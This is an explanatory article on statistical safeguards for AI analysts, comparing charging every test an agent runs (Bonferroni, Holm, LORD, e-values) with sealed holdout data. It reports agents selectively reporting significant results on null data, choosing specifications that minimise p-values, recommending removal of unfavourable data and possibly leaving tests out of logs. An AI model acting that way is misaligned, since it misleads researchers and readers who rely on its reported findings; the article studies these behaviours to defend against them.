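# Free exploration on split data versus charging every test an AI analyst runs

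## What does it mean to charge an AI analyst for its tests?

An AI analyst is a large language model that can open data files, write and run code on them, read the output and decide what to run next. A researcher gives it a data set and a question and gets back a finished analysis, usually one headline estimate with a measure of its statistical significance. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents. The agent may have tried dozens or hundreds of other analyses before reaching its headline estimate, and a reader cannot judge that estimate without knowing about them. Charging the agent for its tests means responding to this search with a stricter standard of evidence or a lower reward. The charge can apply to every test the agent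 runs, or only to a few final tests on data it has not yet seen.

### One agent and one data set

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the data behind a classic economics paper on the minimum wage. Interviewers had surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1992, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. The model had to compare how employment changed in the two states and report the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify.

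That left the agent many choices. It could measure employment as a headcount or as full-time equivalents, with or without managers. It could drop the restaurants that left the survey before the second round, or recode them. It could control for restaurant chain, ownership, region, or none of these. The agent chose full-time equivalents without managers, controlled for chain, and reported that the higher minimum wage had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

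The logs of some 3,000 replays of the same agent, each on a random subset of 150 restaurants, show the usual order of work. In 94% of the replays, the agent inspected variables, missing values and summary statistics in the first tenth of the session. In nearly 98%, it ran some analysis before saving any script. Estimation peaked around the middle of the session, and the write-up began at about the same time. In almost a quarter of the replays, the agent edited the final analysis after starting the report. It was also at least twice as likely to pick a given employment measure, or a given treatment of the chain control, when that choice happened to produce the lowest p-value on its subset. A second AI model reviewed the analyses for serious methodological errors and passed 98.5% of them.

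Each regression is reasonable on its own, but the problem is the looks that came before it. A look is any computation or plot that shows the agent something about the data, whether or not it produces a p-value, so a chart of average employment by chain counts as much as a regression does.

### What a p-value promises

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that the higher minimum wage had no effect on employment. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below a threshold they set, conventionally 0.05. If an analyst fixes the analysis before seeing the data and the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

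The guarantee no longer holds once the data help to choose the analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two possible analyses, and the null hypothesis is true in the first. The agent reports the first analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the other. This is only a mild preference for small p-values, much weaker than searching for the smallest one. Yet among the cases in which the agent reports the first analysis, the p-value is at or below a level u with probability 2u − u². At u = 0.05, the false positive rate is therefore 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%. Agents normally choose their next test after seeing results from the same data, and this adaptive choice breaks the guarantee in the same way.

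A test can also miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it detects one. In a simulated trial of a job programme with 2,000 participants, Gunsilius and colleagues set the true effect on employment at 6.2 percentage points, so that one pre-specified test at a threshold of 0.05 would have 80% power. At a threshold of 0.0025, the same test would detect the effect only about 41% of the time, by the usual normal approximation. Stricter thresholds prevent false positives but miss more real effects, so it matters how much stricter the threshold becomes to account for an agent's search.

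### Twenty tests and two corrections

Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and every null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore about 64%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) points out that this rate exceeds 99% for 100 tests. An agent's regressions on one data set overlap heavily, so the rate for 20 of them is usually below 64%, though still far above 5%.

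The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries, and it is a laxer standard than the family-wise error rate. Sargsyan imagines a system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight, of which about a hundred will look significant by chance even if none is true. The FDR suits large screens like this, because a researcher who runs one can accept 40 reported discoveries of which two are probably false. The family-wise error rate is a better fit for a single headline claim.

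A multiplicity correction is a stricter significance threshold that compensates for running many tests. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, however much the tests overlap.

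The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m (where m is the number of tests), the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. Take four tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.024 and 0.40. Bonferroni compares all four with 0.0125 and keeps only the result at 0.004. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so it keeps the first three results.

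However, Holm's correction still multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, and an agent looking for a compelling result will often report only that p-value. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model that Gunsilius and colleagues ran on the restaurant data, counted 26 specifications behind its finding and applied the Holm correction unprompted, which multiplied its p-value by 26, from 0.027 to 0.70.

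Even that does not make the result formally valid. Both corrections need a family of tests that someone fixed before seeing the data, and the family has to include every analysis the agent would have reported had the data come out differently. An agent's count of the tests it ran does not identify that family. In 200 runs on the restaurant data with the state labels shuffled, the same model's count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

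### The two designs, step by step

Both designs need a harness, the software through which the agent reaches the data and which keeps the log. In the charge-all design the agent pays for every test:

1. The agent may see all of the data from the start.
2. The harness logs every test, with its hypothesis, variables, exclusions, model and p-value. A stricter version logs every look, plots and summary tables included.
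3. The harness charges for each test, either by tightening the significance threshold or by taking something off the agent's reward.
4. The agent reports the findings that pass the threshold in force, and the full log goes with the report.

In the split design the agent pays only at the end:

1. Before the agent starts, the researcher divides the data at random. The exploration data go into the agent's workspace, and the sealed data stay out of its reach.
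2. The agent plots, recodes, excludes and regresses on the exploration data as often as it likes. The harness may log this work but charges nothing for it.
3. The agent writes down its confirmatory tests. A test is confirmatory if its hypothesis, model, exclusions and decision rule were all in place before anyone saw the data that decide it.
4. The harness runs these tests on the sealed data and charges for them alone. Three tests under Bonferroni face a threshold of 0.05/3, about 0.017, whether the agent ran ten regressions beforehand or ten thousand.
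5. The agent reports the outcome of every confirmatory test, failures included, and labels anything else as exploratory.

The charge-all design accounts for the agent's search with a stricter threshold, while an even split leaves less data for the final test. For the 26 specifications on the restaurant data, the charge-all design with Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05/26, or about 0.0019, so a p-value of 0.027 fails by a wide margin. With an even split, the agent could try all 26 on half of the restaurants without lowering the threshold. It would then test its chosen regression at 0.05 on the other half, which has only about 205 restaurants.

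Working systems combine limits on testing with evaluation on separate data. Sargsyan built software in which no program can test a hypothesis without also updating the error budget, the total allowance for false positives across a sequence of tests. The software gives the model's code only the exploration data and runs the tests itself on separate validation data, so the agent can explore freely but each test draws on the error budget. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the agent's prompt states a cap on the number of experiments, and the final evaluation uses a period of data that was absent from the agent's workspace during the search.

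### A stricter threshold and a lower reward

Charging an AI analyst for its tests can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is a multiplicity correction, which changes what counts as evidence. The other is a flat penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for each test from the reward developers use to train or score the agent.

Suppose an agent earns one point for a significant finding and loses 0.01 points for each test. After 20 tests it has lost 0.20 points, but a p-value of 0.03 still counts as significant because the threshold is still 0.05. If all 20 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) is 64%. The penalty can lower that rate only by leading the agent to run fewer tests, and even with five tests the rate is 23%. A Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% for a fixed family of 20 tests,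 without requiring any change to the agent's reward.

The two methods also differ in how they treat each additional test. If the harness recomputes the Bonferroni threshold as the count grows, going from one test to two halves it, from 0.05 to 0.025, while going from 26 to 27 lowers it only from 0.00192 to 0.00185. The flat penalty is 0.01 for every test. Developers can combine the two, but only the correction justifies any claim about error rates.

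### Why the problem is pressing for agents

Scientists had this problem long before they had agents. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. But the time it takes to try another specification limits how many a human analyst tries, and agents have almost no such limit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 specifications over ten rounds and report one of them. An agent's analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the same change in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. An experimenter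 can ask the agent to try another metric or date range and get a reply within seconds. In a number of sessions, the agent even recommended removing the data from unfavourable days.

Being able to run analyses so easily would do less harm if each data set allowed only one correct analysis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told two agents to reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression from the same American health survey, using only defensible choices. One agent found an association (p = 0.0006) and the other found none (p = 0.855).

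That is a single pair of runs, and both agents had their orders. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured the spread on a much larger scale. They used three data sets, each with one hypothesis and one quantity to estimate:

- whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players;
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower;
- whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy positions.

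Four language models worked on each question under five personas, which ranged from a sceptic to an analyst told to find support for the hypothesis. The agents made all the other choices themselves, from data cleaning to the regression model. An AI auditor then read each full transcript and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%.

On the television question, estimates from runs that passed the audit ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Bertran and colleagues traced the spread to ordinary decisions: how many covariates to include, which regression method to use, how to compute standard errors, and whether to pool survey years. The share of runs in which the AI declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one, depending on the data set. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible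 moved the results little. Most of the shift came from prompts that told the AI to search exhaustively and not to use holdout data or multiplicity penalties, which the split and charge-all designs rely on. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with these prompts, against fewer than a quarter of the others, but a gap in support remained among the runs it passed.

The models in this experiment date from 2025, and the influence of personas may fade. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated one of the experiments by Miao and colleagues, in which the agents held opposing beliefs about immigration, the effect disappeared with two newer models. Selective reporting persists, however. Current agents asked for a compelling finding still reported a significant one on 54 to 98% of data sets that contained no effect. Bertran and colleagues see the main difficulty in the number of defensible analyses,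 more than in faulty ones. This makes it harder to charge for every test, because a user can start thirty agents and keep only the report they like. Each agent's log will show a modest number of tests, and the charge will be too small unless someone counts the tests across all thirty.

The choice between the designs depends on two questions. The first is statistical and asks which design gives valid results, and the most power, from a given amount of data. The second is how charging changes the agent's behaviour, since an agent charged for every test has a reason to run fewer tests and to leave some of those it runs out of the log.

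## How does charging every test work, and what can it miss?

Bonferroni and Holm both require the total number of tests, which an AI analyst does not know in advance. It decides whether to run a 27th regression after reading the output of the 26th, and it stops when it has something to report or runs out of time. Charging every test therefore requires an online rule, which sets the threshold for each test as it arrives, using only earlier results, and never revises a past decision.

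Recomputing the Bonferroni threshold as the number of tests grows can overturn earlier findings. A finding with p = 0.004 is significant after twelve tests (0.05/12 = 0.0042) but not after thirteen (0.05/13 = 0.0038), and by then the agent may have built further analyses on it. Letting earlier verdicts stand avoids these reversals but raises the chance of a false positive above 5%. If test number t uses a threshold of 0.05/t, the thresholds for 100 tests add up to 0.26. With independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is then about 23%.

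The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% if the thresholds add up to no more than 0.05, however many tests are run. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, mention the simplest such scheme, which halves the threshold with each test, from 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on. By the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005, so late discoveries become very unlikely. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR, is much more lenient, but it ranks all the p-values together, so it can't be applied until every test has been run.

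### A budget that can grow

*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) introduced an error budget that can rise as well as fall. The analyst starts with, say, 0.05 and risks part of it on each test by choosing that test's threshold. The budget falls by a/(1 − a) if a test at threshold a finds nothing, and rises by a fixed reward, say 0.05, if the test makes a discovery.

Suppose an agent runs every test at 0.01. Each failure lowers its budget by 0.0101, so three failures reduce the budget from 0.05 to 0.0197. A fourth failure leaves 0.0096, too little for another test at 0.01. If the fourth test is a discovery instead, the budget rises to 0.0697. This reward makes sense because the FDR is the share of discoveries that are false, so an analyst who reports more discoveries can include more false ones and stay within 5%. *STAR* (2019), a design for statistical results that others can audit, describes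 alpha-investing as a standard choice for exploration, where nobody knows the total number of hypotheses.

Foster and Stine proved a weaker guarantee than FDR control. It limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. Suppose an agent reports one false discovery half the time and 19 true discoveries the other half. It averages 0.5 false discoveries and 10 total discoveries per report, so it would meet a 5% limit on that ratio. Its FDR is 50%, because in half of its reports the only discovery is false.

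*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) extended the method to a family of rules with more freedom in setting costs and rewards. Javanmard and Montanari later built LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which belongs to that family. They proved that the version below controls the FDR itself, provided that the p-values for true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the other p-values.

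### LORD on five tests

Sargsyan's software uses this version of LORD. The threshold for test number t is

α(t) = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ(t − d)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the initial budget, and the sum runs over every earlier test d that produced a discovery. The weights γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on add up to 1 over an endless sequence. Sargsyan takes them from Javanmard and Montanari:

γ(j) = 0.0772 × ln(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(ln j))

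This gives 0.0535 for the first weight, 0.0116 for the second, 0.0099 for the third, and 0.0004 for the hundredth. The first term of the threshold is the test's share of the initial budget, which shrinks with each test. The second term is its share of the rewards from earlier discoveries. Each discovery adds α − W₀ to the budget, and the largest share of that goes to the next test.

Sargsyan illustrates the rule with five proposed improvements to a program that classifies wines, using made-up p-values, a target of 0.05 and an initial budget of 0.005.

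| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RBF kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Feature scaling | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Feature selection | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. The first test passes, so the second threshold is 0.00247, the sum of 0.0116 × 0.005 = 0.00006 from the initial budget and 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00241 from the reward. Feature scaling has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at the usual 0.05 but is almost 20 times this threshold. The third threshold drops to 0.00057 because the last discovery was two tests earlier. The discovery at test 3 raises the threshold to 0.00290, and the next failure lowers it to 0.00093.

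### What fruitless tests cost

If the agent discovers nothing, only the first term of the formula remains. The hundredth weight is 0.000416, so the 100th test has a threshold of 0.000416 × 0.005, or about 2 in a million. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests would be 0.05/100, or 5 in 10,000, which is 240 times more lenient.

A factor of 10 in that gap comes from the initial budget, which is a tenth of the full 0.05. The remaining factor of 24 arises because no one knows in advance when the agent will stop, so the weights have to be spread over an endless sequence of tests. By Sargsyan's figures, only 38% of the total weight falls on the first 10,000 tests. About 21% falls on the first 100, so an agent that runs 100 valid tests on pure noise has at most about a 0.1% chance of a false discovery, although the target allows 5%.

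Stricter thresholds reduce power. In the simulated job programme from the previous section, one test at 0.05 would detect the effect 80% of the time, compared with about 25% at the Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests and under 3% at LORD's 100th threshold. Even LORD's first test would detect it only about 20% of the time, because its threshold of 0.00027 is already stricter than Bonferroni for 100 tests. Raising the initial budget to 0.025 loosens the early thresholds, with the first at 0.0013 and the 100th at about 1 in 100,000, but it also shrinks the reward for each discovery from 0.045 to 0.025. If a researcher can cap the agent at 100 tests and expects few discoveries, plain Bonferroni is the better choice.

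A discovery restores the budget at once. If the 99th test is the agent's first success, the 100th faces a threshold of 0.0024, over a thousand times more lenient than without that success. The discovery doesn't have to be new or interesting. An agent could confirm that restaurants with more staff have larger wage bills, then use the restored budget to test a doubtful hypothesis. This need not violate the FDR target, because a report with 19 obvious truths and one new but false finding has a false share of exactly 5%. But meeting that target gives little protection to a reader who cares only about the new finding.

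### Two thousand hypotheses

Sargsyan also simulated a much longer search. Each run had 2,000 hypotheses in sequence, about 10% of them real effects, with a target FDR of 5%. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Rule | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 41% | 64% |
| LORD | 1.1% | 29% |

The fixed threshold detects about 128 of the 200 real effects and adds roughly 90 false positives. LORD detects about 58 and makes less than one false discovery per run on average. That could be a good trade for a laboratory that will spend money following up each finding, although LORD misses about 70 more real effects and its FDR is barely a fifth of the permitted level.

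Under the distributions Sargsyan used, Bonferroni for 2,000 tests would have a power of about 20%, and Benjamini–Hochberg, with all the p-values in hand, would reach about 40%. LORD's 29% is about nine points above Bonferroni because it earns back budget, and about eleven below Benjamini–Hochberg because it must decide each test before seeing later p-values.

The simulation favours LORD in two ways. First, its p-values are all independent, whereas those from an agent's regressions on one data set are not. Second, some of its real effects are very large. About 13% of them yield a p-value below one in a million, and each of these refills the budget. The job-programme effect would produce such a p-value less than 2% of the time. An agent looking for effects of that size would go much longer between refills and would face thresholds closer to those of a search that finds nothing.

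### Rules that recover some power

LORD charges for every test, including tests of real effects. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) charges only when the p-value is above a cut-off, 0.5 by default, but charges double. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value exceeds 0.5 half the time, so the average charge is the same as LORD's. A real effect seldom gives such a large p-value, so SAFFRON seldom charges for testing one.

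In simulations with 1,000 tests, SAFFRON detected considerably more real effects than LORD and alpha-investing when many of the tested effects were real, but the three performed about equally when few were. This makes SAFFRON less useful in the most worrying case, where an agent searches through noise for something to report.

SAFFRON's FDR guarantee also requires independent p-values. Javanmard and Montanari note that dependence commonly arises when an analyst reuses the same data for a new hypothesis or chooses the new hypothesis because of earlier outcomes. An AI analyst working on one data set does both all the time. Their modified LORD tolerates any dependence between p-values but uses lower thresholds.

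Recent work handles dependence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, in which case a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) improves e-LOND, an existing rule that controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. The new rules make every discovery e-LOND would make, and sometimes more. For example, if the first test is a discovery, one of the rules reuses the first weight for the second test, while e-LOND uses the second weight. With the weights in Sargsyan's paper, that makes the second threshold 4.6 times more lenient. LLM agents are one intended use. A faster variant computes each decision in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

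This removes the independence requirement, but each e-value must still average at most 1 under its own null hypothesis. If an agent picks a hypothesis because the data already favour it, then computes the e-value on the same data, that average can be far above 1. A guarantee that allows arbitrary dependence between tests does not cover hypotheses chosen this way.

### What counts as a test?

All of these rules take a list of p-values (or e-values) as given. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and an agent's session contains many borderline cases.

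A plot has no p-value, so LORD has nothing to compare with its threshold. The harness could count each plot as a failed test, but agents usually begin with summaries and missing-value checks, and counting twenty of these the same way would lower the threshold for the first real test from 0.00027 to about 0.00001. If the harness leaves plots out, the agent can do much of its searching by eye without lowering the threshold.

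A table of group means raises the same problem. Suppose a data set covers four restaurant chains and the minimum wage had no effect in any of them. The agent prints the average change in employment for each chain, then tests only the chain whose change is largest relative to its usual variation, at the 0.05 level. The log shows only one test, but the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, the same as if the agent had run all four tests and reported the one with the lowest p-value.

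A regression with 20 coefficients can count as one test or 20. If the agent said beforehand that it cared only about the coefficient on the minimum wage, the other 19 are controls and one charge is enough. If it would have written up any significant coefficient, all 20 count as tests. The regression output looks the same in both cases. With LORD and no discoveries, charging 20 tests instead of one lowers the threshold for the next test from about 0.00006 to 0.00001.

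Robustness checks are harder still. An agent may rerun an analysis without outliers or with different controls to see whether its result holds up. If the agent will report the original result whatever happens, these checks involve no selection and should not count against it. But if it would switch to a different specification when a check fails, the checks are part of the search.

LORD can also err in the other direction, by rewarding the agent for redundant checks. If the agent in the wine example had followed its first discovery with a trivial variation on the same test and again obtained p = 0.00009, LORD would have recorded a second discovery and set the third threshold at 0.0030 instead of 0.00057. The agent would have been rewarded twice for one piece of evidence, and if the first discovery was false, the second almost certainly would be too. The theorem excludes this case by assuming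 that the p-values are independent, but a harness that only counts p-values does not prevent it.

Counting p-values misses choices that an analyst makes after looking at the data but without running a test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) treats choosing variables, comparisons or statistical methods in light of the data as implicit multiple testing. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives the example of principal component analysis, which summarises how variables move together. An analyst who uses that summary to define a hypothesis, then tests that hypothesis on the same data, has made an adaptive choice without first computing a p-value.

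One response is to log every look at the data and charge generously for each. This accounts for plots and tables, but it still assumes that a long enough list of the agent's actions contains the information needed for a valid correction.

### A complete log and a false discovery

The following example, similar to one by Nakkiran and Błasiok, shows that this assumption is wrong. An agent has a data set with an outcome and 100 features, all unrelated to the outcome and to each other. There are many more rows than features.

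1. The agent correlates each feature with the outcome. The harness logs all 100 tests. By chance, about half of the correlations are slightly positive and half slightly negative.
2. The agent multiplies each feature that has a negative correlation by −1, so that all 100 correlations are now positive.
3. It adds the 100 features into one score and tests whether the score is correlated with the outcome. The harness logs this as test 101.

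The z-score of each single correlation, its distance from zero in standard errors, behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The sign flips make every z-score positive, so the average is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the 100 z-scores add up to about 80. The score is a sum of 100 independent features, so its standard deviation is √100 = 10 times that of one feature, and the z-score for the final test is about 80/10 = 8. This final z-score varies little across data sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

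Bonferroni for 101 tests requires a p-value below 0.05/101, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.5. The final test exceeds that z-score practically every time. It also passes under LORD, where the threshold at test 101 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.7 if there were no earlier discoveries. LORD would then loosen the thresholds for the agent's later tests because it counts the result as a discovery. The false positive rate is close to 100% even though the log is complete, every p-value in it is the one the software printed, and the correction covers every test.

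More logging does not help. For m features the expected z-score is about 0.8 × √m, while the Bonferroni threshold barely moves.

| Noise features | Expected z-score of the final test | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 4.1 |

The final test gives a false discovery nearly three times in ten with 10 features, and is certain to give one with 1,000 if the data set is large enough to hold them. Dwork and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. The number of questions that can be answered accurately from a data set grows exponentially with its size if the analyst fixes them in advance, but only linearly if the analyst chooses them adaptively and gets ordinary averages as answers.

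An agent can do any of this without intending to. Analysts routinely build composite scores from the variables that correlate with the outcome in the expected direction, and drop weak predictors before fitting a final model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a simulation known as Freedman's paradox, in which the analyst keeps only the variables with significant t-statistics and then fits a regression on them. The regression shows significant relationships even though none of the variables is related to the outcome.

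Bonferroni allows tests to overlap, but it needs each p-value to be valid for its own hypothesis. The 101st p-value is not valid, because the agent built the hypothesis from the same noise that determines the test's result. LORD makes a similar assumption. Its thresholds depend only on which earlier tests were discoveries, and its proof requires each new p-value to be valid given those outcomes, but the agent has also seen every sign, estimate and plot. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues reject sequential rules like alpha-investing when nothing restricts the analyst's choices. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) relates the damage to how much information about the data has reached the analyst. The number of tests is a poor measure of that information, since 100 signs were enough to invalidate the final p-value in the noise example.

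### Tests the agent might have run

A Bonferroni correction does work here if it counts every score the agent might end up testing, which the agent could have listed before seeing any data. Each of the 100 features can enter with a plus or a minus, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible scores, or about 10³⁰. Dividing 0.05 by that number gives a threshold that corresponds to a z-score of almost 12, well above the observed 8. The agent computed one of these scores, but the correction has to count them all because different noise would have led it to a different one.

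The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths, and Miao and colleagues adapted the phrase for the title of their study of AI analysts. It affects even a researcher who runs a single test and isn't trying to find a significant result. With the four restaurant chains, the log contains only one test, but the right correction is for four.

With only four chains, a researcher can list all the alternatives. In a real analysis, they include every recoding, exclusion, control variable and subgroup that the agent might have chosen after every possible intermediate result. Dwork and colleagues think accounting for all of these is possible in simpler studies but often impractical in complicated ones. In principle, a researcher could rerun an AI agent many times on reshuffled data to see what it tends to do, which is easier than having a human repeat the analysis.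 But each rerun costs money, and the results hold only for that model, prompt and set of tools.

A cautious correction does not solve this problem either. Even a full correction for 2¹⁰⁰ scores would be too small if the agent could also have squared the features or dropped rows, and it is so strict that a real effect with a z-score of 8 would fail. With fresh data, the final test needs no correction for the earlier search. Suppose the agent keeps the 100 signs it chose and computes the same score on new rows. The new noise is independent of the old signs, so the expected z-score is zero, and a single test at 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time, however many scores the agent tried or might have tried.

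## How does free exploration with sealed data work?

Researchers can rarely go back and survey another 410 restaurants to get fresh data for the final test. The split design instead seals part of the existing data set before the analysis starts and saves it for that test.

### From Cox to a third party

The statistician David Cox analysed an idealised case of this method in 1975, and *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) describes and reanalyses it. An analyst has samples from several populations and suspects that one of them has a mean above zero. The analyst splits each sample into two portions, picks the population with the largest mean in the first portions, and tests only that population on its second portion. Cox put the method's efficiency at about 80%. He also pointed out its main drawback, that two people who apply it to the same data can get different answers because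 the split is random.

Vovk simulated the problem by splitting each of ten data sets 100 times. When the effect was moderate, whether a result was significant depended strongly on the split. An AI agent that draws its own split could also exploit this by redrawing it until the final test succeeds. Someone else should therefore draw the split, once, and record the random seed.

Vovk's remedy is to use e-values instead of p-values and average them over many splits. Let a be the chosen population's mean in the first portion and b its mean in the second, both measured in standard errors of b. The e-value is then exp(ab − a²/2). With a = 2 and b = 2.5, it is exp(3), or about 20. If the null hypothesis is true, b is pure noise and the e-value averages exactly 1, whatever a was. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so analysts can average over many splits, and two who each use 100 will nearly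 agree. An AI agent would need a new session for every split, with no memory of the others, and different sessions would pick different hypotheses. The average would then test only whether there is an effect anywhere, which is less than most researchers want to know.

In Cox's example, nothing stops the analyst from looking at the second portion early. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, proposed that an independent third party hold it. The researchers send their data to the third party, which splits it, scrambles the identifiers so that nobody can reconstruct the split, and returns one part. The researchers explore that part, present their results at seminars and revise the analysis for referees. Once a journal has accepted the paper, they run the agreed analysis, unchanged, on the other part, and the journal publishes those results.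 The editor decides before anyone knows the result of the final test, which removes one reason for journals to favour positive findings.

Fafchamps and Labonne wanted an alternative to the pre-analysis plan, a list of hypotheses and methods that researchers file before they see any data. Such a plan can contain only what the researchers thought of in advance, so they can write a better one after exploring half of the data.

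### The procedure

The researcher first chooses the unit, which is the smallest part of the data that is independent of the rest. In the restaurant data, the unit is the restaurant, because each one appears in both survey rounds. In a trial that assigns a treatment to whole villages, it is the village. The researcher then divides the units at random, before anyone plots or tests the data. If certain subgroups matter, the researcher should stratify the draw so that both parts contain enough of each.

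Next, someone seals one part of the data. Fafchamps and Labonne suggest that a professional association run a website where data collectors deposit the data before the researchers receive it. For an AI agent, a technical barrier can seal the data instead. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent's code the training labels and the unlabelled test cases, but only a separate evaluation program could read the test labels. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave a file alone is much weaker, because, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* notes, written instructions do not bind an agent the way executable code does. In that paper, the agents were told not to combine the assigned forecasting method with others, but they drifted into doing so when progress stalled.

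The agent now explores its part of the data without charge. When it has finished, it writes down a short list of confirmatory tests in enough detail that another program could run them without making any decisions. One entry for the restaurant data might look like this:

| Item | Frozen entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The higher minimum wage raised full-time-equivalent employment |
| Exclusions | Restaurants with no employment figure in either survey round |
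| Model | Change in employment regressed on state, with controls for chain |
| Direction | Positive (one-sided test) |
| Decision rule | Significant if p is at most 0.05/3, as one of three tests |

Fixing the direction lowers the z-score required at a threshold of 0.05/3 from 2.39 for a two-sided test to 2.13 for a one-sided test. But a large fall in employment would then count as a failed test, and the agent could report it only as an exploratory result.

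The researcher can prove that nobody changed the list later by publishing its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The hash does not prove that the agent had no access to the sealed data when it wrote the list, so the researcher must rely on the barrier to prevent that access.

The harness then runs the frozen tests once and corrects for the number of tests. Fafchamps and Labonne give the example of 20 outcomes, of which seven are significant in the exploration data. A Bonferroni correction for seven tests sets the threshold at 0.05/7, or 0.0071, compared with 0.0025 for all 20. They advise using theory, robustness checks and colleagues' comments to shorten the list further, rather than carrying over every significant result mechanically. An important hypothesis can stay on the list even if it was not significant in the exploration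 data.

Finally, the report lists every confirmatory result, including failures. Fafchamps and Labonne recommend publishing the exploratory results in an appendix, where readers can compare the two sets of estimates.

### Why the number of looks drops out

Let X be the exploration data and Y the sealed data. The agent works on X, makes random choices R, and produces a list of J hypotheses. The argument that its search needs no correction has five steps.

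1. Take any hypothesis that someone named before seeing data. If its null is true, the p-value computed from Y is at or below a level t with probability at most t.
2. Now suppose the exploration is over, so that X and R have taken particular values x and r. The agent's list depends only on x and r. Given those values, it is as fixed as a list that someone wrote years ago.
3. Y is independent of X and R, so knowing x and r does not change the probabilities for Y. For every true null on the list, the probability that its sealed p-value is at or below t, given x and r, is therefore still at most t.
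4. The length of the list, J, is also fixed given x and r. With a threshold of 0.05/J, the chance of at least one false positive is at most J × 0.05/J = 0.05, even if the J tests overlap.
5. This limit holds for every possible x and r, so it holds on average over all of them.

The argument does not depend on how many times the agent looks at the exploration data. It also holds if the agent studied plots that yield no p-value or built a composite score from 100 noise features. A poor search can waste the sealed data on a false hypothesis, but the false positive rate stays at or below 5%.

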